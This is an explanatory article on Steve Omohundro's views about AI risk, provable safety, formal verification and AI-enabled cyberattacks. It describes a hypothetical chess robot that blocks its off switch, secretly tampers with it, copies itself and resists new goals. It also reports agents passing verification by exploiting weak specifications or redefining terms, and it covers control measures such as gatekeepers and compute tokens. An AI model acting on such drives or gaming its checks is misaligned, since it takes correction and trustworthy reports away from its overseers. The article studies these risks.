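# Steve Omohundro's public commentary on AI developments since 2022

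## Who Omohundro is and which of his statements can be read

Steve Omohundro is an American computer scientist who has written about the dangers of powerful artificial intelligence since 2008. He became known in that field for a paper on the "basic AI drives". He expected AI systems to develop these tendencies, such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources, regardless of the goals their designers gave them. Since 2023 he has mostly written about mathematical proof as a remedy. He argues that people can rely on powerful AI only where a proof rules out the harmful action, and he judges new models, security failures and freely downloadable AI by that standard.

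### Career

According to his website, *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, Omohundro earned degrees in physics and mathematics at Stanford and a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, then became a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois. He designed the parallel programming language StarLisp at the company Thinking Machines, wrote the 3D graphics for the program Mathematica, and developed balltrees, a data structure for searching large sets of points quickly. Later he was chief scientist of the startup AIBrain and a research scientist at Meta, where he worked on generative models and simulation. He now runs Beneficial AI Research, which he founded to work on AI safety.

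The blogger Peter (2008), in *Steve Omohundro on AI Risks*, reported from a talk that Omohundro had largely stopped building intelligent software because he was concerned about how to specify an AI's goals safely. One cause was a flaw in a goal he had proposed, which included the AI shutting itself off after a set time. Carl Shulman pointed out that such an AI would also consider the small chance that physics is not what it appears to be, which could upset its calculation. By 2021 Omohundro was building AI again, at Facebook. In 2023 he returned to safety with a plan for using proofs to control AI, which he outlined in a talk at MIT in May. In September, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which he wrote with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, presented the plan as the only path to guaranteed control.

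The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave its *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024) to Omohundro, Batya Friedman and, posthumously, James Moor for laying the foundations of computer ethics and AI safety. The award is for people whose work the institute thinks has had too little recognition. Tegmark co-founded the institute, so the award is not an independent endorsement of the plan he shares with Omohundro. The institute praised Omohundro as an early advocate of aligning AI with human values, and its announcement does not mention mathematical proof.

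### The basic AI drives

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with thinking ability comparable to a human's. In it, Omohundro disputed the assumption that an AI with a harmless goal will be harmless. His usual example is a robot that plays chess. According to the transcript, *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), he used it at the conference to respond to the roboticist Ron Arkin, who had ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied that even chess robots could do harm.

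In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued that a robot whose goal is to play good chess will play none once somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on. The robot doesn't need to fear death. To illustrate, suppose it ranks its options by how many games it can expect to win, and it expects to win 1,000 more if it keeps running. When its owner reaches for the switch, allowing the shutdown gives it zero expected wins, while trying to block the switch with a one in ten chance of success gives it 100. A robot that only maximizes wins will therefore try to block the switch.

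Other drives follow in the same way. More computing power would help the robot play better chess, so it should acquire it. Better algorithms would also help, so it should improve its own. Several robots can play more games than one, so it should copy itself. And if the owner wants to give it a new goal, it should resist, since a robot with a different goal will play less chess.

Omohundro thought these tendencies could be overridden. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he described a drive as something a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts" it. In the example above, a penalty for touching the switch that outweighs 100 games would be such a contradiction. But by 2016 he was warning that simple proposals tend to create complicated incentives that lead to the same behavior in another way. For instance, a robot that is penalized only when caught has a reason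 to secretly interfere with the switch.

He also allowed exceptions. A machine whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to protect itself, though he considered such goals perverse and irrelevant to most real systems. When some critics accused him of treating machines like people, he answered that the logic covers anything trying to accomplish something, including companies, insect hives and bacteria.

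It is harder to say whether AI systems will pursue goals consistently enough for this kind of calculation to describe them. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro predicted that they would, because learning and self-improvement would push almost every sufficiently powerful system toward the same architecture. This was a forecast about machines that nobody had built yet. The chess argument shows what follows if the forecast is right, but it isn't evidence for the forecast itself.

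### From what AI wants to what AI can do

In 2016 Omohundro still proposed better goals as the remedy. He called for an engineering discipline to design goals in line with human values, and wrote that he had seen no evidence that this was extremely hard.

By 2023 he no longer thought that remedy was sufficient. In a summary of his May talk at MIT, Omohundro called existing alignment methods very important but too "soft" to give "hard" guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro gave two main reasons. The first is that training a model to behave well weakens bad behavior without removing it, and a determined adversary can still bring it out. The second is that a company that gives its own models good goals can't stop other people from downloading an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and retraining it for a harmful purpose.

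So Omohundro and his co-author turned to the AI's surroundings: the chips it runs on, the machines it can operate and the networks it can reach. They argued that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They had in mind devices, which Omohundro calls provable contracts and gatekeepers, that check an AI's proposed action against fixed rules before it takes effect.

Comparing the chess robot with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat professional players at the board game Go, makes the change clear. Omohundro discusses AlphaGo in *Regulating AGI*, an essay from late 2025. AlphaGo's goal is very similar to the chess robot's, but he considers it no risk to people because it can only make moves on a Go board. It has no access to its own off switch, regardless of what it would do with that access.

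This was a change of emphasis toward constraints. Tegmark and Omohundro trace the plan partly to a paper Omohundro wrote in 2013, and in 2014 he was already suggesting that smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically, could hold AI systems to legal and safety rules. He has not given up on goals either. In his statement for the 2024 award, he spoke of designing AI "with appropriate goals and constraints".

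### Formal verification

The plan depends on formal verification: proving mathematically that a precise model of a system has a stated property. The statement of that property is the specification. Alan Turing showed how to prove programs correct in 1949, and a very small program is enough to show what such a proof involves. This one finds the largest number in a list `a` of `n` numbers:

```
largest := a[1]
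i := 1
while i < n:
    i := i + 1
    if a[i] > largest:
        largest := a[i]
return largest
```

The specification requires that, for any list with at least one number, the result be at least as large as every number in the list and also be in the list. The second requirement is easy to forget. Without it, a program that found the largest number and added one would pass. For example, given 3, 8 and 5, it would return 9.

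The proof rests on an invariant, a fact that stays true throughout the loop. At the start of every pass, `largest` is the largest of the first `i` numbers. This is true at the outset, when `i` is 1. Each pass compares `largest` with the next number and keeps the bigger one, so the fact is still true at the end of the pass. The loop must stop, because the gap between `i` and `n` shrinks by one each time. When it stops, `i` equals `n`, so `largest` is the largest of all `n` numbers. The proof covers every list of every length, whereas testing the program on a million lists would not show for certain that it works on the next one.

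Dafny, a programming language that Tegmark and Omohundro describe, automates part of this work. The programmer writes the code and the specification, then adds hints where the software can't complete the proof. These are hints like those used above, such as the invariant and the reason the loop ends. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is more general software that checks every step of a formal proof, whether about a program or a theorem in pure mathematics, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

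The important point for AI safety is that finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. If each symbol had only two possible values, a proof 40 symbols long would be one of about a trillion candidates. Splitting it into two proofs of 20 symbols each would cut the search to about two million, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI that breaks problems into subgoals to do well. Checking is much simpler, and they point to a checker for the proof system Metamath that is 300 lines of Python. A person can therefore accept a proof from an AI without trusting the AI, provided that the checker is sound and nobody has tampered with it. For the same reason, they would let AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker.

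Engineers have had these tools for decades but have rarely used them because the work is so laborious. People have written and verified seL4, the core of an operating system, but Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as gargantuan. They divide such a project into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. AI would take over all of them except the specification, which they want humans to write with AI's help.

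Two other abilities matter to the plan. Verified software synthesis means generating a program together with a proof that it meets its specification. Autoformalization means using AI to turn ordinary mathematics or requirements into statements that a proof assistant can check. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro hopes to apply autoformalization to the manuals and textbooks in which engineers and scientists already write down their rules. He notes that formal texts have so far been four to ten times as long as the informal ones.

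A proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification, and only in the model. The proof above depends on `largest` keeping its value until the program changes it. On some memory chips, it might not. In a Row Hammer attack, certain patterns of memory access flip bits that the program never touched. Omohundro raises this problem himself and proposes extending the proof to show that the code also never accesses memory in a dangerous pattern. The extended proof covers only the dangerous patterns that somebody has included in the model.

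Specifications raise a similar difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to write one stating that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That is true of a sentence in English, but a mathematical version first needs a model of the computer that includes every route of access, which takes much more work. The two men concede that a requirement such as not driving humanity extinct is harder still to specify, and propose starting with the easier ones. Omohundro and his critics disagree mainly about how far the method can be extended.

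### The record

Omohundro comments on AI news on the social network X as @steveom. A search of web archives, newsletters, articles and forum threads found none of his X posts from 2022 to 2026, so any account of his views has to draw on what he published or said elsewhere.

The 2023 sources are the May talk, the September paper and a podcast interview. The fullest source for 2024 is a series of forum comments, mostly from August and September, in which he answered critics of formal verification. In a later reply he mentions OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models from the winter of 2024–25. *Regulating AGI* followed in late 2025. He also gave a recorded talk, "Provable AI Safety", at the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly online series. The notice of the recording is dated 23 February 2026 but gives no date for the talk, which may be older.

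These sources differ in how well they show Omohundro's own views. He wrote the 2023 paper with Tegmark, and it doesn't indicate which claims are whose. He wrote the essay alone and had time to prepare it. In the forum comments he was defending a position against objections, often on points his opponents had chosen. The comments are therefore the best evidence of how he handles criticism, but a poorer guide to what he would have raised unprompted.

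No statements by Omohundro are available from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and his blog has no entries between July 2021 and May 2023. At most one talk is available from 2026. His reaction to a model in the week of its release is available only for OpenAI's o1, in September 2024.

The least commentary is available on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a general result that training which reduces a bad behavior without eliminating it will not withstand adversarial prompts. No dated comment by Omohundro on any particular jailbreak has been found.

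## What he concludes from AI releases, security failures and agents

Most of Omohundro's comments on AI news support a single argument. He expects attackers to gain AI that can find the flaws in almost any system people depend on. He argues that training models to behave well won't prevent this, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and that legal penalties won't either, because courts can't punish people they can't identify. But he expects the same advances to make proofs easy enough to produce that engineers can rebuild important systems without the flaws.

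### Flaws that people tolerate

In August 2024 Omohundro pointed to several recent failures, none of which involved powerful AI. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had crashed computers around the world in July, and he put the cost at $5 billion. In another comment, he wrote that some 420 Boeing jets were carrying passengers despite having defective parts. When Politico reported that hackers had found vulnerabilities in voting machines, with no time left to fix them, he remarked that people had been working on the machines' security for decades. He also cited Sinkclose, a newly published flaw in AMD processors dating back to 2006, which may force owners to throw away their computers if an attacker exploits it.

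The CrowdStrike and Boeing failures came from careless engineering, not attacks. Omohundro connects such failures to AI with an argument about testing. When people use a program the way its testers did, the test results give an upper bound on how often it will fail. If a program fails on one input in a billion, ordinary users will almost never come across that input, and the company can fix the flaw if they do. But the low failure rate doesn't protect against an attacker, who looks for that input and can then use it to make the program fail at will.

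In his view, people have been protected so far because few attackers have the skill for this kind of search. He expected AI to end that shortage. He described a system that knows every published vulnerability and can use specialists' tools for taking software apart, and asked how long it would be before teenage hackers could download one. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro cited an early example from a project called CyberGym, where AI agents found 15 previously unknown flaws in the latest versions of large software projects. He also cited a review's forecast that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term, though a coordinated effort could reverse this.

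He applies the same reasoning to physical objects. A burglar can open many front doors without skill by tapping a filed-down "bump key" with a mallet. Omohundro would prefer a lock that separates the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that probing the keyhole reveals nothing about the right key. He also listed ten crimes that someone could commit for profit by hijacking self-driving cars, including murder for hire, insurance fraud and blocking roads to extort money.

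These examples are good evidence that serious flaws are common and that people leave them in place for years, but weaker evidence that AI will find every one. Tegmark and Omohundro base that claim on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, not on incidents. The case for better security doesn't depend on this claim, since one usable flaw is often enough for a break-in.

### Models that anyone can retrain

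AI companies mainly try to prevent misuse by training their models to refuse harmful requests. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the company builds a model of which answers people prefer and uses it to adjust the AI. Companies also use red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior so developers can correct it. Omohundro calls this work valuable, but in a 2024 comment he objected that it would "do nothing to address the hundreds of millions of open source AIs" that people can easily retrain for cyberattacks.

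In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro gave the example of a powerful language model whose weights leaked to the public within a week after Meta gave academic researchers access to it. Two years later, Omohundro noted that people had downloaded Meta's openly released Llama models more than a billion times and could retrain them on the graphics cards sold for home computers.

He also worried that capable models were getting smaller. A government could regulate dangerous AI if it needed a trillion-dollar data center. But in early 2025 he took DeepSeek's R1 and Microsoft's rStar-Math, a method for teaching small models to solve mathematics problems, as signs that even a model running on a phone might be able to cause harm. He was extrapolating from mathematical skill, since neither result was about causing harm.

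Jailbreaks raise the same doubt about training. Because a determined user may get past a model's refusal, Tegmark and Omohundro would make the harmful action unavailable, so that persuading the model achieves nothing. This works better for a model that operates a machine than for one that only answers questions. If a jailbroken model explains how to make a poison, the harm happens later in a laboratory, so the safeguard has to be on the equipment or ingredients there.

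### Why he expects liability law to fail

Another possible remedy is to make developers pay for the harm their AI causes. In *Regulating AGI* (November 2025), Omohundro accepts the reasoning that the prospect of lawsuits gives companies a financial reason to make products safe, because they have a duty to make money for their shareholders within the law. Although cases can take years and juries are unpredictable, he considers liability workable for the AI of 2025, but he expects it to fail for AGI.

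The reason is that deterrence depends on getting caught. Suppose that skipping a safety measure saves a developer $1 million and causes $10 million of harm. If the victims can always identify the developer, it pays the $10 million and ends up $9 million worse off. If they can identify it only one time in 20, the expected payment falls to $500,000 and skipping the measure is profitable. Omohundro expects AGI to make identification much harder. It could break into computers and erase the records of what it did, and people could use retrained open-weight models anonymously or make an attack look like someone else's work.

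He had made a similar point about AI agents in September 2024, arguing that laws restrain people because people care about fines and prison. If someone releases harmful agents anonymously, there may be nobody to fine or imprison, and the agents themselves have no reason to care about either punishment.

His partial solution is a provenance record, a reliable history of who created a model or a piece of content and who has changed it since. Sony already makes cameras that cryptographically sign each picture so that anyone can detect later changes. Omohundro suggests that cloud providers similarly compute a hash of each AI model, a short code that changes if the file changes, and put it in a signed record. Social networks, email services and drone manufacturers could then block models and AI-generated content that lack a valid record.

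People could still run unrecorded models on their own computers. Omohundro answers that the harm generally comes from what a model does in the world, so the check can happen where it acts. Such records would restore some of the deterrent effect of liability, but only on the part of the internet that requires them. A legislature could also make the company that first published the weights liable, since that company is usually easy to identify. This might discourage future releases, but it wouldn't recall the copies people already have.

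He also criticizes proposals, such as those from the G7, to keep "humans in the loop" by having a person approve an AI's decisions. He thinks people are too slow for this and take in too little information, and that giving them the final say makes them targets for manipulation, bribery and blackmail. He prefers "Humans-Define-the-Loop", in which people set the rules in advance and machines enforce them.

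### The models that might make proofs cheap

Omohundro follows new AI models closely because his remedy depends on them. In August 2024 he singled out DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then the best open model for writing proofs in Lean, and Harmonic, a startup that had just announced a record on MiniF2F, a standard set of mathematics problems. Citing experts, he expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a mathematics PhD by 2026.

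OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September. That week Omohundro wrote that he had been waiting for language models to become proficient at theorem proving, verified software synthesis and autoformalization, and that o1 "may be the enabling event". As evidence he quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who had tried the model. Tao could imagine a model this capable being extremely useful for formalizing mathematics if it were trained specifically on Lean and built into the software people use to write proofs. Tao was describing a tool that didn't exist yet, so his comment supports only the possibility that o1 would be the enabling event.

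In the same comment he pointed out that these abilities would also help with cyberattacks and social manipulation. He concluded that people might need to put rough protections in place quickly, before they could build the infrastructure he ultimately wants. By early 2025 he thought OpenAI's o3 appeared superhuman in mathematics and "perhaps" in the three abilities he had been waiting for.

In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro reported that the best recent theorem-proving models from DeepSeek and Kimina had solved 88.9% and 92.2% of the MiniF2F test problems. For software, he cited VERINA, a project that studies how well language models can write code together with proofs, and judged that the models did not yet perform well enough to affect the software industry. His best evidence at that point came from mathematics problems, while his plan mostly needs proofs about software and machines.

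### From specification to hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro use DNA synthesizers, machines that build DNA to order, as an example of equipment that needs protection. They describe a terrorist group that has an AI design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. The provable contracts that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would apply at several points, including the synthesizer, the drones and the chips that run the AI, so the group would have to defeat all of them.

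The synthesizer's contract could work as follows. The machine builds a strand one chemical letter (A, C, G or T) at a time, and a program decides which valve to open next.

1. **Specification.** A biosafety board approves a list of sequences. The specification is that the machine must never build anything else. Suppose that the list includes GATTAC, which is far shorter than a real order.
2. **Program and proof.** An AI writes a program that opens the valves in the right order, along with a proof that it meets the specification. The proof can use an invariant: after each step, the strand so far matches the beginning of GATTAC. It also has to show that the program stops after the last letter.
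3. **Checker.** A small program that the AI did not write checks every step of the proof.
4. **Gatekeeper.** If the proof is valid, the gatekeeper lets the program operate the valves. Otherwise nothing happens.
5. **Secure hardware.** The checker, the list and the cryptographic keys that unlock the valves are in a tamper-resistant part of the machine. If its sensors detect an attempt to open or alter it, it erases the keys and the synthesizer stops working.

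If the AI hides an instruction in the program to build a different sequence after January 1, an inspector who runs the program in December will see it make GATTAC every time. But the program doesn't meet the specification, so no valid proof exists and the gatekeeper won't run it. The main attraction of this approach is that the AI has to prove its program is safe, so nobody has to find the hidden instruction or even suspect that there is one.

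Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that DNA synthesizers should not operate "without a proof of safety", which could suggest that a computer would work out which DNA is dangerous. After a critic raised the example in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, Omohundro explained that he had meant a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board could draw up. The proof is much easier this way because it does not have to show that the approved sequences are harmless, but a biologist with a new sequence has to wait for the board.

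The guarantee also depends on the hardware. Somebody who swaps the bottles of A and G will get a different strand from the same program, so the machine needs sensors that can detect the swap. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors and provable tamper detection among the unsolved problems. They also acknowledge that erasing the keys creates a new weakness, because an attacker who only wants to disable the machine can trigger the erasure.

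They propose provable metacontracts, which are rules about changing other contracts, because the board will need to change its list from time to time. A metacontract could require the board to vote before adding a new sequence.

Provable contracts generalize the smart contracts that already run on blockchains such as Ethereum. The programmer of a smart contract must spell out what it will do in every situation, whereas a provable contract states only the requirements an action must meet, and the AI has to find one that meets them. Omohundro adds that zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could protect trade secrets. A company could show that its product meets a rule without revealing its design.

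The paper and his later comments set different requirements for the AI itself. In their summary, Tegmark and Omohundro envision a world in which every deployed AGI consists of code with a proof attached. They expected that this code would generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models appear too messy to verify. Other AI would have to extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary software. In 2024 Omohundro instead emphasized that the complex AI can remain a black box, provided that it produces a simpler program or plan with a proof of safety. In his view, an AI that can't do this "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". This condition is much easier to meet because it doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

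### Agents, computing power and copying

By late 2025, AI companies were building agents, models that can use tools such as search engines and databases to carry out tasks on their own. Omohundro warned that uncontrolled agents would have the drives he described in 2008. In early 2025 he had argued that people don't need AI with its own goals, and could instead give a powerful AI a precisely stated problem and receive a solution with a proof that it is correct. This works well for designing a circuit that multiplies two numbers. It is harder to see how it would work for keeping a customer happy, a goal nobody knows how to state precisely.

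Where people do use agents, Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply the old computer security principle of least privilege, which gives each program access only to what its job requires. They complained in 2023 that some AI systems already had almost unrestricted access to the world. A provable contract could enforce the principle and also govern several agents at once. In an auction, for example, each agent would have to prove that its bid follows the rules before the bid counts.

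They would limit computing power through the chips themselves. Each chip would need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running, an idea they credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. If each token runs one chip for one particular hour, a regulator that issues a project 10,000 tokens for each hour limits it to running 10,000 chips at a time, regardless of how many it owns. If the regulator stops issuing tokens, all the chips stop when the current hour ends. They compare this to bacteria that scientists have bred to need a rare chemical, so that the bacteria die if they escape from the laboratory.

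The same tokens would limit copying, because an AI that copied itself onto other chips would need tokens for those chips too, and all the copies would share a fixed supply. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest programs that expire on a set date and chips that work only in certain places. A clock and a GPS receiver in the secure hardware would check the time and location. None of these measures requires the AI to have good goals, so an AI that wanted more copies of itself would still lack the tokens to run them.

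This holds only if the AI can't get other chips, and the chips people already own have no such restrictions. Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global standard that all makers of powerful hardware would have to follow. They compare it to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before selling a drug, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically. They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them.

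In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro acknowledges that people with untracked computers will be able to run and modify any model. A gatekeeper on a DNA synthesizer can still protect it. But the limits on computing power and copying would take effect only as restricted chips replaced the old ones.

### A pause in AI development

Omohundro signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In August 2024 a critic argued that the early steps of Omohundro's plan were too modest for the plan to be an alternative to a pause. Omohundro replied that pausing "would be great if it were possible". He thought the letter had led to good discussion but had not slowed development. He expected a pause to be unstable and to gain a little time at best, and he wanted people to spend that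 time developing the pieces of provable safety.

*Provably Safe AI* (bgold, 2024) summarizes a conversation between Omohundro and the AI safety researcher Ben Goldhaber. Its background is a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted very rapid progress in AI. Omohundro found Aschenbrenner's timeline technologically plausible but added that social upheaval could change it drastically. If the upheaval led to war, for example, data centers and chip factories would be likely targets, and their loss could slow AI down.

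In the longer term he wants limits that don't depend on laboratories continuing to agree. He describes a possible future in which secure infrastructure puts an absolute cap on the world's total computing power and on uncontrolled self-improvement. People would be free to do anything that doesn't harm others or the infrastructure. He considered the human response the biggest uncertainty, and suspected that large changes would not begin until AI had caused disasters.

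## Whether AI provers and AI attackers have arrived as he expected

Omohundro's case depends on proofs becoming easy to produce before attackers do too much damage. In a forum comment in August 2024, he wrote that several experts expected AI systems based on language models "to reach human PhD level at theorem proving by 2026", and that he believed this would "open the floodgates" to applications in safety and elsewhere. In a summary of Omohundro's conversation with Goldhaber, published the same month, bgold also put PhD-level proving about two years away. Powerful AI should then be able to "rapidly replace" today's insecure code with provably correct code.

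Omohundro took the date from the experts' forecast and added the prediction about the floodgates himself. He didn't define PhD level in the comment or give a date for the applications. When a commenter offered to bet against some of the projects he wanted, he declined, saying he was arguing that they should happen, not that they would. His forecasts are therefore firmer about AI's future capabilities than about how people will use them.

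### Theorem proving

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth outside force can make a fluid "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. The dispute affects how much credit the AI deserves for the idea, but not whether the proof is correct.

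In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. If a method tries every choice, each extra variable doubles the work. Researchers had found methods that multiply the work by only about 1.3 per variable. The hypothesis was that no method could bring this factor arbitrarily close to 1, and the AI found one that does. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reported that the result came with a proof checked in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

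Few people with a PhD in mathematics settle questions like these, so the experts' forecast was, if anything, too cautious. But both results came from AI companies with enormous computing power, and Omohundro's plan needs proofs that ordinary engineers can afford. Lwin (2026) provides better evidence on cost in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*. Lwin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to prove all 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an undergraduate mathematics contest, at an average cost of $4.72 each. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) noted in *A benchmark for vericoding* that a leading system had proved just over half of those problems as of August 2025.

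### Verified programs

AI began to improve at proofs about programs later than at proofs in mathematics, but has improved almost as quickly. In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark reported success rates for "vericoding", his name for verified software synthesis, of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

The figures come from the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, who include Tegmark. They collected 12,504 specifications, most of which a program of under 100 lines can meet. One task is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of digits, smallest place first. Given 3 (`1, 1`) and 5 (`1, 0, 1`), the program should return 8 (`0, 0, 0, 1`). The specification requires that every digit of the result be 0 or 1 and that the result equal the sum of the two inputs.

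The model receives the specification and fills in the missing code and proof. If the checker rejects the answer, the model sees the error messages and tries again, up to five times on most tasks. In Rust, unlike in Dafny, the model has to handle machine details, such as numbers too large for the memory set aside for them. The researchers suspect that Lean's rate is low because the models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics.

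Tegmark's percentages count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model solved 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Rust and 17.9% in Lean. Tegmark also said that success at an easier task, proving that an existing program meets its specification, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 68% is for one model in 2024, while the 96% is for several models combined in 2025. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, still a large improvement.

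Newer models can now solve nearly all of the smaller tasks. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean tasks. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of them in 2025. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% with the original procedure and reasoning turned off. Yao then let it reason, build on its earlier attempts and search Lean's library of known mathematics. It solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten calls to the model and 95% within 50. The 95% isn't directly comparable with Tegmark's 27%, because Yao left out groups of tasks whose specifications were less reliable.

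The 423 tasks include all 189 from VERINA, the project on which Omohundro based his cautious assessment in late 2025. About six months after that assessment, GPT-5.4 solved 96.3% of the VERINA tasks when given the specification.

Larger programs are harder to prove correct because their parts depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 projects based on real software, including blockchain protocols and distributed systems. Each project has several files and many specifications. An agent had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it meets every specification. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 projects. Every agent failed to finish the same ten projects. Finishing matters because an attacker may need only one property that the agent failed to prove.

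In most of the unfinished projects, the agent failed to find invariants that many of the proofs need. The agents tested were also older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Lwin used GPT-6 Astra to complete a proof of about 28,600 lines, though a person gave it strategic guidance.

### Proving the right thing

When an AI proves a famous theorem, mathematicians have already agreed on the statement, but a programmer writing a new specification has no such agreement to rely on and can easily leave a gap. In the binary addition task, for example, a program could return `0, 0, 0, 1` followed by a million more zeros and still meet the specification, because every digit is 0 or 1 and the value is still 8.

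Real agents exploit such gaps, though not necessarily on purpose. *P³* (2026), another study of verified software synthesis, reports that agents sometimes met a specification with a program that had exponential running time, because the specification didn't limit running time. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one.

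Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful solutions by hand. They judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from the original, so in roughly a quarter of these successes the AI had proved something other than what the task's original author intended.

An agent can also change what a specification means without editing its text. Suppose the theorem is that a program returns the greatest number in a list. Lwin points out that if the agent redefines "greatest" to mean "in the list", the theorem looks the same and Lean accepts the proof, but the program can return any number in the list. Lwin's system guards against this by blocking such redefinitions and having a second AI review the result without seeing the first one's work. So a person who wants to accept a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it has to protect the definitions as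 well as the checker.

The proofs still have value despite these problems. A weak specification can rule out many flaws, and somebody can strengthen it later. But because of these problems, an AI that can prove almost anything doesn't automatically produce safe software.

### Replacing the software people use

Verified software protects people only once they install it, and in May 2026 Yao wrote that formal verification was still rare in production, although some verified software for cryptography and compilers had shipped. In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark said his group was verifying Signal, which he expected to be the first formally verified messaging app. Verifying one app would be a useful demonstration, but far from the rapid replacement of insecure code that Omohundro and Goldhaber had discussed.

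Omohundro did expect the transition to be difficult. In 2024 he wrote that older systems, which weren't designed for verification, would be vulnerable in the meantime, and that the period might involve "great hardship and loss of life". He thought programmers wouldn't need to learn formal verification themselves, only to realize that it matters and have AI do it. The results in Lean make having AI do it much more realistic than it was in 2024, but companies still have to decide that the work is worth doing.

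### AI attackers

The strongest evidence on attackers is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a December report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about five hours, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A model had first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April, and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

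The conditions favored the models. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The test therefore shows what the models can do to a well-secured network that nobody is watching, but not what a member of the public can do with them.

The same model was less successful against real products. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested it with challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated Elite. Omohundro expected AI that could find the flaws in almost any system, and GPT-6 Astra fell well short of that, at least in this test.

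Omohundro also expected attackers to use models that anyone can download. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers combine automated hacking software, originally built for security testing, with cheap open models or commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses. The agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop (November 2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

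This supports Omohundro's view that safeguards on a company's own models won't stop attackers. It also fits his expectation that AI would let more people carry out attacks. But it weakens his claim that people need proofs to be safe. If ordinary measures such as installing updates stop nearly all of today's attacks, most organizations can do a lot to protect themselves without proofs.

That may not last. Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, an essay from summer 2026, puts American AI companies only a few months ahead of freely available models. If the gap stays that small, attackers could download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra during 2027. Zero Energy already had better security than many real networks. Only a week after its more reassuring finding, the NCSC responded to the test in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*,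 writing that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organizations.

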